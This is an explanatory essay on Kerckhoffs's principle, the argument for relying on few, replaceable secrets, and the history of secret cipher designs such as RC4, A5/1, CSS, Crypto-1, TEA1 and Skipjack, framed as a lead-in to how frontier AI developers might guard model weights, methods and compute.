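# Kerckhoffs's principle and what must be kept secret in frontier AI

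## What does Kerckhoffs's principle say, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designing ciphers, which scramble a message so that only the intended reader can recover it. Under the rule, a cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key, a small secret that the correspondents share and can change. Petitcolas (2023) writes in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* that security must lie "in the choice of its keys only". The rule is named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris and published it in a French military journal in 1883. Cryptographers still design by it. It also bears on which secrets a large organisation can expect to keep when it depends on them. The companies that build the most capable AI models now face that question, because they hold several very different things that rivals,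 thieves and foreign governments would like to have.

### Cipher, design and key

A cipher's design is its general procedure and any tables or devices it needs. Its key is the particular choice that two correspondents make within that procedure. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon compared a cipher to a machine with controls, where the machine is the design and the setting of the controls is the key.

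*La cryptographie militaire* gives an example simple enough to follow by hand, with the word *Champigny* as the key. The correspondents number its letters in alphabetical order (A is 1, C is 2, G is 3 and so on), which turns the word into 241685379. They then divide the alphabet into blocks of nine letters and rearrange each block in that order, putting its second letter first, its fourth letter second, and so on. The last block has only eight letters, so they skip the 9.

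| Message letter | A B C D E F G H I | J K L M N O P Q R | S T U V W X Y Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher letter | B D A F H E C G I | K M J O Q N L P R | T V S X Z W U Y |

With this table the order *Tournez les positions de l'ennemi* ("turn the enemy's positions") becomes VNSRQHY JHT LNTIVINQT FH JHQQHOI. A receiver who knows the word *Champigny* can rebuild the table and use it in reverse to decrypt the message. If the correspondents fear that someone has learned the word, they keep the same procedure but pick a new word, and the old one doesn't help anyone read new messages.

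This cipher is weak, and Kerckhoffs said that ciphers of this kind offer no security at all. About one in five letters in ordinary French is an E. The most common letter in the message above is H, which appears five times out of twenty-eight and does stand for E. From there a codebreaker guesses short words and uses them to work out the other letters. Kerckhoffs thought one line of text was generally enough to do this. A cipher can therefore have a key and still fail, so the principle requires a design that stays secure when the enemy knows everything except the key.

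### An army on the telegraph

*A French cipher from the late 19th century* (Géraud-Stewart and Naccache, 2020) notes that the war of 1870–71 between France and Prussia was the first major European conflict with extensive use of the telegraph. Commanders could send orders across a whole theatre of war within minutes, but enemy scouts could slip behind the lines and tap the wires. *The Rise Of Field Ciphers* (Goebel, 2023) adds that armies had become too spread out for the older practice of issuing codebooks. It was very hard to get the books to units on the move, and nobody could realistically stop the enemy from obtaining some of them.

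France entered the war badly prepared to encipher its messages. When Marshal Bazaine complained in August 1870 that he had no means of doing so, the general staff could offer him only an old diplomatic code with no military vocabulary, according to Arboit's *L'émergence d'une cryptographie militaire en France*. An 1874 regulation required the army to encipher its dispatches as far as possible, and General Lewal, a former head of the French staff college, wanted every commander of a column or post to have a cipher, in peace as well as in war. But Kerckhoffs reported in 1883 that hardly anyone below the commanders-in-chief used one.

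The army did have a code dictionary, a book that lists words and phrases with a number beside each. In the second part of *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs critiqued a published dictionary of this type, by a M. Brunswick, that also used a key. The sender looks up a word, rearranges the digits of its number by an agreed formula, and adds an agreed amount. Suppose the book gives 4913 for *colonel* and 2734 for *régiment*, and the key is to swap the digits within each pair and add 214. *Colonel* becomes 9431 + 214 = 9645, and *régiment* becomes 7243 + 214 = 7457.

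A codebreaker who has the book needs to guess only two words correctly to find the key. The codebreaker tries the possible rearrangements of the digits in the words' code numbers, 4913 and 2734, subtracts each result from the corresponding intercepted number, and finds that only one rearrangement leaves the same remainder, 214, for both words. That rearrangement and remainder are the key, which the codebreaker can use to decrypt the rest of the dispatch. Without the book, the codebreaker can't start this calculation. Although the system had a key, its security therefore depended on keeping the book secret, and everyone who was to read the messages needed a copy.

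The book also caused problems for its owners, who could not read messages when it was elsewhere. In January 1871 the Prussian general Werder could not immediately read a dispatch from royal headquarters because his dictionary was in a suitcase on a distant carriage. In 1877 an Ottoman official mistakenly took the deciphering book with him when he left for a few days, and telegrams piled up that the commander-in-chief could not read.

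### The six requirements

Kerckhoffs set out what a military cipher would have to satisfy:

1. It must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.
3. The correspondents must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
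5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

Kerckhoffs's principle is the modern name for the requirement that the system not need secrecy. The security practitioners Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that computers have made the requirements about telegraphy, portability and ease of use largely irrelevant. They also think that readers who remember the principle tend to forget the adjacent requirement, that users be able to replace the key. Confining a system's secrecy to a key helps little if nobody can change the key once it leaks.

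### Why the design must not need secrecy

Kerckhoffs's argument starts from who will use the cipher. A few isolated people who exchange letters for a short time can choose from many ingenious methods, and can agree on a new one if the old one stops being safe. An army, Kerckhoffs wrote, needs one method that its commanders can use for an unlimited time. The commanders cannot change their conventions whenever they like, and they should not carry any paper or object that would help the enemy read an intercepted dispatch.

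Kerckhoffs used the word "secret" for the material part of the system (the tables, dictionaries or mechanical devices needed to apply it), not for the key. He argued that if too many people held this material, the system could be compromised at every engagement in which any one of them took part. This could happen without junior staff taking bribes, because honest officers can lose their baggage when they lose a battle. Thieves could also take the material. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

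An army can respond by giving the secret to fewer people, but this was also part of the complaint. The need for secrecy confined enciphered correspondence to the commanders-in-chief, so everyone else sent unenciphered messages or did not write. Kerckhoffs gave an example from 1814, when ciphers had fallen out of use: Napoleon's staff sent the orders recalling his garrisons in plain French, and the enemy captured most of them. Géraud-Stewart and Naccache describe the same problem after 1870: field officers had to learn secret codes, but any officer trained in them might defect, and an enemy who knew how the codes worked could break practically all of those then in existence.

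Kerckhoffs conceded that the better code dictionaries protected messages more reliably than any other known method. He thought them practical and safe for foreign ministries, because diplomats' staff, papers and luggage were inviolable in every civilised country and their trained clerks had time to check each transmission. A field army had little hope of keeping the same book secret, because of how many people held it and where they took it.

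Kerckhoffs therefore urged the war ministry, which was considering a replacement for its dictionary, to give up secret methods. It should accept only a procedure that military schools could teach openly, that pupils could share with anyone, and that neighbouring countries could copy. He also wanted officers to learn codebreaking, because people who have never broken a cipher make mistakes that reveal the key of a good one.

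Kerckhoffs expected the objection that no cipher can be completely unbreakable if the enemy knows how it works. He granted that a mathematical guarantee was impossible under his conditions, but replied that practical unbreakability was enough and could be achieved. Shannon later showed that perfect secrecy, in which an intercepted message reveals nothing about its content, is possible even against an enemy who knows the design, but requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. A word that an officer can memorise does not provide that many, so ciphers with short keys have to rely on the labour needed to break them.

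Kerckhoffs also disagreed with other critics, who thought the whole standard too high. They argued that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, and that the key can always be changed anyway. He found this plausible at first sight, but some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as a report from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. And once the enemy has solved one dispatch, it can immediately read every other dispatch sent with the same key, including those that officers everywhere will keep sending for some time. Kerckhoffs wrote that the ability to change the key was essential, but he called it a "deceptive advantage" ("un avantage trompeur") that an army should not count on through the countless upsets of a long campaign.

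Kerckhoffs still relied on keys, but he was warning against using key changes to excuse a weak cipher. He showed how a codebreaker can stack a dozen very short messages written with one key and solve them together, column by column, and he concluded that correspondents must use a different key for every dispatch. Yet he doubted that an army on campaign would manage to change keys constantly. A secret that people can replace in principle protects them only if they change it routinely or find out that it has leaked, and if the new one reaches everybody in time.

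### "The enemy knows the system"

According to ARCSI (2019), a French association of cipher specialists, people before Kerckhoffs trusted a cipher because its procedure was secret, and the habit persisted long after him. Shannon instead assumed throughout his mathematical theory that "the enemy knows the system being used". He acknowledged that this might seem unrealistic, since codebreakers often do not know what system they are facing, but he called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe". He also considered it realistic in the long run, because the users of any system must expect the enemy to find it out eventually.

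His second answer was that hiding the design may add little security. If a codebreaker does not know which of three familiar types of cipher produced a message, the choice of type can be treated as an extra part of the key. Trying all three types takes at most three times as long as trying the most laborious one, whereas adding one letter to a key of random letters multiplies the number of possible keys by twenty-six.

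In RISKS Forum's *Risks Digest 25.71* (2009), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin gave the version engineers tend to quote, which is that a system should be designed on the assumption that opponents know it in detail. A former official of the US National Security Agency's computer security centre had told him that the standard assumption there was that serial number 1 of any new device went to the Kremlin.

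Bellovin was trying to clear up a common misreading. People often shorten the principle to "no security through obscurity", where security through obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Eugene Spafford, in CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, accepts some of the blame for spreading that slogan in the early 1990s through talks and a handbook on Unix security. Bellovin pointed out that Kerckhoffs never told people to publish everything, though the slogan is easily read that way. A design must remain secure if published, but whether to publish it is a separate decision for its owners. Bellovin saw nothing wrong with keeping such a design secret to make attacks harder, provided nobody relies on the secrecy.

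At the end of his article, Kerckhoffs mentioned a new cipher machine that had just come before the army's telegraph commission. It seemed to him to meet every requirement on his list, including the one about not needing secrecy, but he declined to describe it, on grounds of propriety.

Another good argument for publishing ciphers differs from Kerckhoffs's. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, argue that open discussion has led to better ciphers by repeatedly exposing weaknesses that the inventors had missed. This benefit depends on capable outsiders examining the design and reporting what they find. Kerckhoffs's argument holds even without outside review, because it is based on how hard it is to keep a secret that an army has to give to thousands of people and carry into battle.

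### Weights, methods and compute

Petitcolas draws a general rule from the requirements on secrecy and keys: any secret in a security system is a potential point of failure, so the system should have as few secrets as possible, and they should be easy to replace. To apply this rule to a frontier AI model (one of the most capable models of its time), we first need to identify what its developer might want to guard.

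A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model. A method is a technique for building or running models better or more cheaply, such as a way of preparing training data or getting the same result from less computation. Researchers can carry a method in their heads. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models. Much of what people know about chips can leak like any other knowledge, but the chips are physical goods, so learning where they are does not give a thief possession of them.

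Kerckhoffs's key was a word that a handful of officers could remember. If it leaked, they could change it, and the enemy's copy would be useless. Are weights, methods or compute like that key, or are they closer to the code dictionary in the general's suitcase?

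## Why is a key easier to guard than a design?

A key is easier to guard than a design because fewer people need to know it, its owners can change it, and outsiders have almost no chance of working it out. Breaking these advantages down into five properties helps because other secrets may have only some of them.

### Five properties of a guardable secret

A secret is easier to guard when it has few holders, meaning people or machines with enough access to give it away. If a bank tells two managers the combination of its vault, it has only two people to vet beforehand and to question if the combination gets out. The French code dictionary, by contrast, had a holder in every place where someone had to read a dispatch.

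A key's owners can replace it after a leak. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, once accidentally leaked the private key that its servers used to prove their identity. In *Secrets, Key Rotation, and the Role of Automation*, Querna recounts that GitHub switched to a new key, which inconvenienced developers who had set their machines to accept only the old one. But GitHub did not have to redesign anything.

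People can use a key without showing it. Someone standing behind a user in a busy office may still see the password they type. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes one remedy, in which the user carries a list of passwords and crosses each one off after a single use, so an onlooker learns nothing that will work again. The paper also describes computers that store each password only in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse. The computer scrambles whatever the user types and compares it with the stored version, so a thief who copies the stored list still doesn't have the passwords.

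A key is easier to guard than a design because nobody can guess a long, random key or find it independently. Four letters are too few: Saltzer and Schroeder counted 456,976 possible passwords of that length, and a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second. Length can't protect a fact about the world or a good solution to a known problem, such as a design, because other people who study the same problem can find it too.

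Finally, the system's behaviour does not reveal the key. The cipher built on the word *Champigny* failed in this respect, because a codebreaker could work out its table from the messages alone.

A key of 128 random bits, a common length in modern ciphers, has all five properties. It is a string of 128 zeros and ones, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. Two machines can share it without any person reading it, use it internally while sending only encrypted messages, and generate a new one at any time. There are 2^128 possible keys, about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion machines that each tested a trillion keys a second would take about 5.4 billion years, on average, to find the right one. A researcher can't deduce the key either, because it was chosen at random and not to solve a problem.

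Whether messages reveal the key also depends on the cipher. With a good cipher, a codebreaker who studies the output can't find the key much faster than by trying every possible key. The key must also be properly generated and protected. In *Illegitimi non carborundum*, Rivest (2011) listed among the field's assumptions that people can generate unpredictable keys and keep them secret, then reminded the audience of Murphy's law. A 128-bit key derived from a date of birth gives hardly any protection, even though it is as long as a random one.

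The design of a cipher compares badly:

| Property | Random 128-bit key | Cipher design |
|---|---|---|
| Few holders | Two machines are enough | Designers, manufacturers, repairers and often every operator |
| Replaceable | Generate a new key and distribute it | Invent, test, build and distribute a new system, then retrain its users |
| Usable without being seen | The key stays inside the device | Every device or manual contains the design, and an enemy can capture one |
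| Impossible to guess or rediscover | 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities | Other cryptographers work on the same problem, often with the same ideas |
| Not revealed by behaviour | Yes, if the cipher is good | Sometimes: weak designs leave patterns in the messages |

The output of a strong cipher may not show which cipher produced it, so the design might stay secret. But as Shannon noted, a codebreaker can still try each familiar type of cipher.

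### Counting the holders

The chance of keeping a secret falls exponentially with the number of holders if each holder gives it away with probability p in any one year, independently of the others. N holders all keep it for t years with probability (1 − p)^(Nt), because each of the Nt person-years must pass without a leak. For small p this is approximately e^(−pNt).

Suppose p, the chance that any one holder leaks the secret in a given year, is 0.1%. Over ten years, five holders accumulate 50 person-years, and the secret stays safe with probability 0.999^50, or about 95%. Five hundred equally reliable holders accumulate 5,000 person-years, and the probability drops to 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%.

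The half-life of a secret is the time after which it has an even chance of having leaked. Setting e^(−pNt) equal to one half gives t = ln 2/(pN), or about 0.693/(pN). This is about 139 years for five holders (0.693/0.005) and about 1.4 years for 500 (0.693/0.5). For 500 holders to keep a secret as long as five, each would have to be a hundred times less likely to leak.

Staff turnover makes a secret that nobody can change harder to keep, because people who leave still know it. If 100 of the 500 holders leave each year and are replaced, 1,500 people will have learned the secret by the end of the decade. They will have held it for a total of about 10,000 person-years instead of 5,000, and the chance that the secret survives falls from 0.7% to about 0.005%. An organisation that guards a key can change it when someone leaves, so that only the people who still need the key hold it.

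Requiring two secrets instead of one also improves the odds. Saltzer and Schroeder called this separation of privilege, and gave the examples of a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. If five people hold one key and a different five hold the other, each key has about a 4.9% chance of leaking within ten years at the same p, and the chance that both leak is about 0.24%. This works only if the two groups really are separate. If both keys are on one computer, a single break-in exposes both.

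### Changing the secret after a leak

Keeping a design secret usually depends on its never having leaked, because an enemy who learns it in the second year still knows it in the tenth. The owners of a key can recover from a leak by changing the key, so a thief can read new messages only until the owners notice the leak and finish the change.

With 500 holders and a p of 0.1%, a leak occurs after two years on average. If the owners take 30 days to notice it and one day to change the key, they are exposed for 31 days per leak, or about 4% of the time. If they could not change the secret, they would almost certainly lose it for good within ten years. With five holders and a replaceable key, exposure averages less than four hours a year.

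Changing a leaked key doesn't stop an enemy from using it to read recorded messages that the owners enciphered with it. The owners may also never notice the leak. Saltzer and Schroeder considered relying on detection instead of prevention, and compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in easily but has to damage the cabinet, so the owner finds out. They thought detection was hard to achieve with computers, because breaking in usually causes no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the changes and alter the records.

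An organization can change its keys on a schedule, even when nothing seems wrong. If a key expires every day, a single undetected leak exposes at most one day's messages. Devnexus' *Long Live Short Lived Credentials*, a talk for software developers, proposes keys that stop working within hours. It argues that millions of passwords and keys keep turning up in plain text online, and that changing one after an attack is far too late. Short-lived keys still do not stop a spy who stays in place and passes on each new key.

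Replacing a key also takes practice. A 2024 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, warned that changing the credentials of a running service requires precise coordination between systems and can fail in many ways. But it argued that common strategies work in most cases, and that even a one-off change is worthwhile because it exposes weaknesses nobody had examined.

Gantmann and Akhawe think people forget the requirement that a key be replaceable, and a manufacturer could easily overlook it. Suppose it builds one permanent key into every copy of a device and publishes everything else. The key is then the only secret, as the principle requires, but in practice it has become part of the design. Every buyer holds a copy of the key, and once one of them extracts it, the manufacturer has to replace all the devices.

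### How often do people leak?

The 0.1% above is an illustration, and real leak rates are hard to find. The best-known attempt to estimate one comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used three real scandals to estimate p and work out how long large groups could hide a faked moon landing or a cure for cancer. The first was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The third was misleading forensic work at the FBI.

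Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, its chance of having done so was at least one half, and then solved for the lowest p that fitted:

| Case | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest of these rates, which favors the conspirators. Even so, a group that wants to keep its risk of exposure below 5% can have at most 1,257 members if the secret must last ten years, and 125 if it must last a century.

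Grimes's model is almost the same as the simple formula. It gives the probability of exposure as 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)), which treats a group's chance of leaking within one year as a constant rate. The two agree for small groups, but Grimes's rate cannot exceed one leak a year. For 500 holders, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, his model gives the secret about a 2% chance of surviving ten years, compared with 0.7% under the simple formula.

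The choice of p makes a much bigger difference. The illustrative 0.1% is about four times Grimes's highest estimate and about 240 times the lowest. The simple formula gives these chances of keeping a secret for ten years:

| Yearly leak chance per holder | 5 holders | 500 holders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest) | 99.98% | 98% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes's highest) | 98.8% | 29% |
| 0.1% (illustration) | 95% | 0.7% |

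There are good reasons to doubt the lowest figure, which would mean that 500 people could easily keep a secret for a decade and would weaken the case for having few holders. It comes from the PRISM case and counts the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, though Grimes acknowledged that far fewer people probably knew of the programme. The science writer Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, suggested that the real number could have been hundreds or even tens. If it was 300, the same calculation gives a leak rate a hundred times higher.

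Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, raises objections that mostly suggest Grimes's estimate is too high. All three secrets in the sample came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the sample may overstate how often people leak. Grimes also counts Tuskegee as a secret only from 1947, when, in Grimes's view, the failure to give the men penicillin made the study unethical. Hagen replies that officials had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers the estimate from 4.2 to about 2.6 per million. The Tuskegee researchers had also published their results in medical journals throughout, so it is doubtful whether the study was a secret of the relevant kind.

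Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also revealed relevant information. Little came of these disclosures until Snowden produced proof. This is a strong objection to a model of public scandals, but it matters less for a technical secret. A rival who receives the design of a cipher can test it without having to persuade newspapers that it is genuine.

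The paper also contained a mathematical error in its treatment of groups that shrink as their members die. Grimes had applied the number of people left at the end to the whole period, so the total chance of exposure could fall over time. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients springing back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with an integral that adds up the risk as the group changes. The conclusions rested on the results for groups of constant size, which did not change.

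In the same online discussion, Robbins objected that three cases couldn't yield a general leak rate when one figure was more than fifty times the others. Chris Bauch, the journal's editor for the paper, answered that three estimates were better than none. That seems a fair defence of publishing the paper, but it gives little reason to trust any particular value of p. Whatever the value of p, though, a secret with five holders has a half-life a hundred times as long as one with 500.

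### What the simple formula leaves out

Even this ratio assumes that holders leak independently, which is often untrue. If 500 people read a document on one server, an intruder who breaks into the server gets it, and the number of readers hardly affects that risk. A scandal or a round of dismissals may also tempt many holders to leak at once. Adding a person to a group that shares computers and grievances therefore adds less risk than the formula suggests. A group of five with one badly secured laptop, however, may be at more risk than its size implies.

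Holders also know different amounts. A clerk who has seen one page of a design can't give away the rest, so counting everyone in the building overstates the number of real holders. Grimes responded to this objection in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), which kept the lowest leak rate and used the corrected formula. Grimes argued that dividing up knowledge can't protect a scientific fraud, because outside scientists investigate the same questions and would find the truth for themselves. This argument about rediscovery is a good one for claims about viruses or vaccines, but it doesn't show that dividing up a secret design is useless.

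Holders also differ in reliability, and an attacker will look for the weakest. When their chances of leaking differ, the formula still works if the sum of those chances replaces pN. Suppose 499 holders each have a yearly chance of 0.01%, and one, who has large debts and a foreign creditor, has a chance of 10%. That person accounts for two-thirds of the total risk. Better training for the other 499 would achieve little, but the organisation may not know which holder to worry about. The more people who hold the secret, the more likely it is that one of them is a risk like this.

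Undetected leaks are the hardest gap to fill. Grimes's cases are known because someone wanted the public to know. A spy who sells a cipher design wants to keep the sale secret, and so does the government that buys it, because the cipher's owners would stop using it if they found out. Such leaks are missing from the data unless someone later confesses or opens an archive. Grimes's model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, which would have to include theft. For secrets that foreign governments are actively trying to steal, the true leak rate could be well above any estimate based on three cases of whistleblowing.

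### From ciphers to security in general

This argument also applies outside cryptography. Saltzer and Schroeder included it, under the name "open design", among eight principles for protecting information in computer systems. They wrote that protection should rest on "specific, more easily protected, keys or passwords", not on attackers' ignorance of how the system works. Like Kerckhoffs, they thought it unrealistic to keep a widely distributed system secret. They added that many reviewers can examine an open mechanism without endangering it, and that sceptical users can check for themselves that it is adequate before relying on it.

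The security writer Bruce Schneier applied the idea beyond computers. In *Homeland Insecurity* (2002), a profile by the journalist Charles Mann, Schneier treats every secret as a potential point of failure, as Petitcolas does, and calls secrecy "a prime cause of brittleness". A brittle system works until one part gives way and then fails completely. In Schneier's example, airport security, many staff have to know the procedures for screening passengers and luggage, and passengers can watch some of these procedures in use. If safety depends on keeping the procedures secret, one careless employee can compromise every airport that uses them, and the airports cannot quickly replace them.

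Schneier distrusted plans to make a system safer by adding secrecy. In *Internet Shield* (2003), he argued that secrecy mostly contributes to a false sense of security. People who think nobody knows about a weakness have less reason to fix it.

A thief who obtains a key can read everything it protects, but the owners can replace a key more easily than a design. If a system must depend on some secret, its designers should choose whatever is easiest to change. A bank can change the combination of a safe in minutes, whereas changing a lock mechanism that it uses in every branch could take months, so it should rely on the secrecy of the combination.

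Saltzer and Schroeder meant their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If part of a system violates one, its designers should check that they have dealt with the danger or that it is unimportant. This allows for secrets that are valuable for what they contain, which an organisation has to keep even though they are hard or impossible to change.

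## What happened to ciphers whose designs were kept secret?

Secret cipher designs in mass-market products have usually come out, and most of the well-known ones then proved weak. These five spread to millions of devices:

| Cipher | What it protected | Introduced | Full design public | Key length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC4 | Web traffic and early Wi-Fi | 1987 | 1994 | Variable, often 40 or 128 bits |
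| A5/1 | Calls on GSM mobile phones | 1991 | 1999 | 64 bits, of which networks long used only 54 |
| CSS | Films on DVD | 1996 | 1999 | 40 bits |
| Crypto-1 | MIFARE Classic travel and entry cards | 1994 | 2008 | 48 bits |
| TEA1 | TETRA radios | 1995 | 2023 | 80 bits, cut internally to 32 |

Intelligence agencies have a better record with designs that they kept in their own equipment, as far as anyone outside can tell.

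### RC4 and A5/1

Ronald Rivest designed RC4 in 1987 for RSA Data Security, which sold it as a trade secret in its software toolkits. Every customer had a working copy, but in a form that people can't easily read. In September 1994 someone anonymously sent readable code to the cypherpunks, a mailing list of privacy activists. sterndark (1994) reposted it to public newsgroups and called it a reverse-engineered trade secret, meaning that someone had worked out the design from the finished product. *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat* (King, 1994) reported that the company and outside experts saw no danger to existing networks.

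They were right for some years. In 2001, researchers published a serious weakness in how RC4 prepares itself from a key, and it ruined WEP, the first encryption system for Wi-Fi. But RC4 still protected about half of connections using TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, when Rivest and Schuldt proposed a successor in *Spritz* (2014). Schneier (2014), in a post also titled *Spritz*, put the best attacks "at the edge of practicality" after more than 25 years. The internet's standards body banned RC4 from TLS in February 2015, through Popov's *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites* (2015). RSA Data Security lost its exclusive product because of the leak, but RC4 remained useful for two more decades because its security had not depended on keeping its design secret.

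A5/1, which encrypts the radio link between a GSM phone and the network, did much worse. Every handset contained the cipher, and manufacturers and operators received the specification under confidentiality agreements. An outline leaked in 1994. In 1999 Marc Briceno and colleagues recovered the full design from an ordinary phone, and within months Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner had found an attack. After a large one-time calculation, a PC could find the key in about a second from two minutes of a call. Networks had also set ten of the key's 64 bits to zero, which made a search of all possible keys 1,024 times shorter.

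GEA-1, a cipher for mobile data, has a similar history. In *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, Alich, Askeland and colleagues describe both ciphers as secret designs that turned out to be weak, arguably on purpose. Researchers who obtained GEA-1 and analysed it in 2021 found that its 64-bit key gave only 40 bits of security.

### DVDs and travel cards

The Content Scramble System (CSS) was meant to stop people from copying films. Manufacturers of DVD players signed licences that required them to keep its design secret, and each received keys to build into its players. Once companies sold players as PC software, anyone could study one. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two anonymous collaborators released a program that unscrambled DVDs. They had got the algorithm and a key from a software player whose key was poorly hidden.

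The film industry could respond to a leaked player key by leaving it off future discs, but the key still opened every disc already in the shops. Within weeks, Frank Stevenson showed that someone copying a disc didn't need a player key. Because of flaws in the cipher, finding a disc's key took about 2^25 steps (34 million) instead of the 2^40 (1.1 trillion) that a 40-bit key should require. A home computer of the time did it in under 18 seconds. Switching to a better cipher would have made new discs unplayable on the players people already owned.

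Researchers discovered the secret design of the Crypto-1 cipher without a leak. Philips introduced the cipher in 1994 in MIFARE Classic, a cheap contactless card that transport systems in London and the Netherlands later adopted. Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz ground down a card's chip layer by layer, photographed the circuits through a microscope and worked out what they computed. They presented their first results in December 2007. A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen separately recovered the cipher by studying how cards and readers communicate.

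NXP, which had taken over the Philips chip business, went to court to stop the Radboud group from publishing. In July 2008 a Dutch judge refused to block publication, reasoning that any harm would come from NXP's sale of a flawed chip, not from an article about it. By 2009 the group could recover a card's key in under a second on ordinary hardware.

### TEA1, the radio cipher

TETRA is a radio standard for police, emergency services, armed forces and operators of infrastructure such as railways and power grids. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted it in 1995, and more than 100 countries now use it. ETSI published most of the standard but kept the ciphers secret. It gave them only to manufacturers it had vetted, under confidentiality agreements, and required those manufacturers to protect their products against reverse engineering.

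Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) describe in *All cops are broadcasting* how they extracted the ciphers anyway. They chose a Motorola radio that stored its cipher as encrypted software and decrypted it only inside a protected part of the processor. A programming error let them run their own code on the radio. They then timed the processor as it decrypted data and worked out the decryption key from tiny differences in speed. Motorola had encrypted the software with AES, a strong public cipher, but this method let the researchers bypass AES without breaking it. They recovered three ciphers from different versions of the radio's software: TEA1, for general use, TEA2, for European emergency services, and TEA3, for emergency services elsewhere.

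TEA1 takes an 80-bit key, but its first step reduces the key to 32 bits, and everything after that depends only on those 32. Meijer and colleagues tried all 4.3 billion possibilities in about 52 seconds on one gaming graphics card. At that speed, searching all 80-bit keys would take about 460 million years.

In July 2023 ETSI (2023) denied that this was a backdoor and said export controls had determined the encryption's strength. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's TETRA committee, told the journalist Kim Zetter that a cipher with the full 80 bits of strength could not have been exported. He also thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. According to Crypto Museum, the researchers responded by running their attack on a 1998 laptop.

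The export rules may well explain why TEA1 is weak, but not why it looks stronger than it is. Alich and colleagues point out that ETSI could have complied by openly giving the cipher a 32-bit key. Manufacturers knew about the reduction, but Murgatroyd conceded that the real key length was not public. The buyers, who included police forces and armies outside Europe, therefore knew less about their own protection than anyone who had obtained the specification.

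After extracting the ciphers, Meijer and colleagues learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum already had TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source. The Bochum team had noticed the same weakness and did not intend to publish. In slides on the project, Meijer (2023) judged that the most capable adversaries probably had the specifications too, either by theft or through one of the many manufacturers around the world. Murgatroyd knew of no attacks on TETRA, but agreed with Zetter that an intelligence agency would not announce one. TEA1 was therefore secret for at most the 28 years between its introduction and its publication.

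Secrecy also seems to have discouraged researchers from studying the public parts of TETRA. Meijer and colleagues found that an attacker who imitates a base station can feed a radio a false time and make it reuse an old scrambling sequence, which helps the attacker decrypt recorded messages. The attack works whichever cipher the radio uses, and anyone could have found the flaw in the published standard. The team suspects that few people looked because outsiders had no access to the ciphers and could not easily test what they found.

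Nobody can repair TEA1 in a way that still works with existing radios. An operator that wants a different cipher has to update or replace every device on its network. ETSI had new ciphers ready in 2022 and at first kept those secret too, which Murgatroyd attributed to strong recommendations from governments. In November 2023, after the disclosures, ETSI announced that its committee had agreed to publish all the TETRA ciphers, old and new, and said that public scrutiny finds flaws before a cipher goes into wide use (ETSI, 2023). The new ciphers were published in 2024, so buyers can now find out that one of them, TEA7, takes a 192-bit key but has the strength of a 56-bit one.

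### Secrets that agencies kept

The NSA designed Skipjack, a cipher with an 80-bit key, for the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, and the government would keep copies of the keys so that investigators with legal authority could listen. The NSA classified the cipher, put it only in tamper-resistant chips and let five outside cryptographers examine it. They reported that year that they saw no significant risk of anyone breaking it.

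In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip while defeating the government's access to the keys. He didn't need to know how Skipjack worked, because the fault was in the system around it. The NSA declassified the cipher in June 1998. Skipjack scrambles its input in 32 rounds, and Eli Biham and colleagues soon found an attack on a 31-round version, though it was only slightly faster than trying every key. A margin of one round is small by academic standards, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher, so the five years of secrecy had not hidden a broken design.

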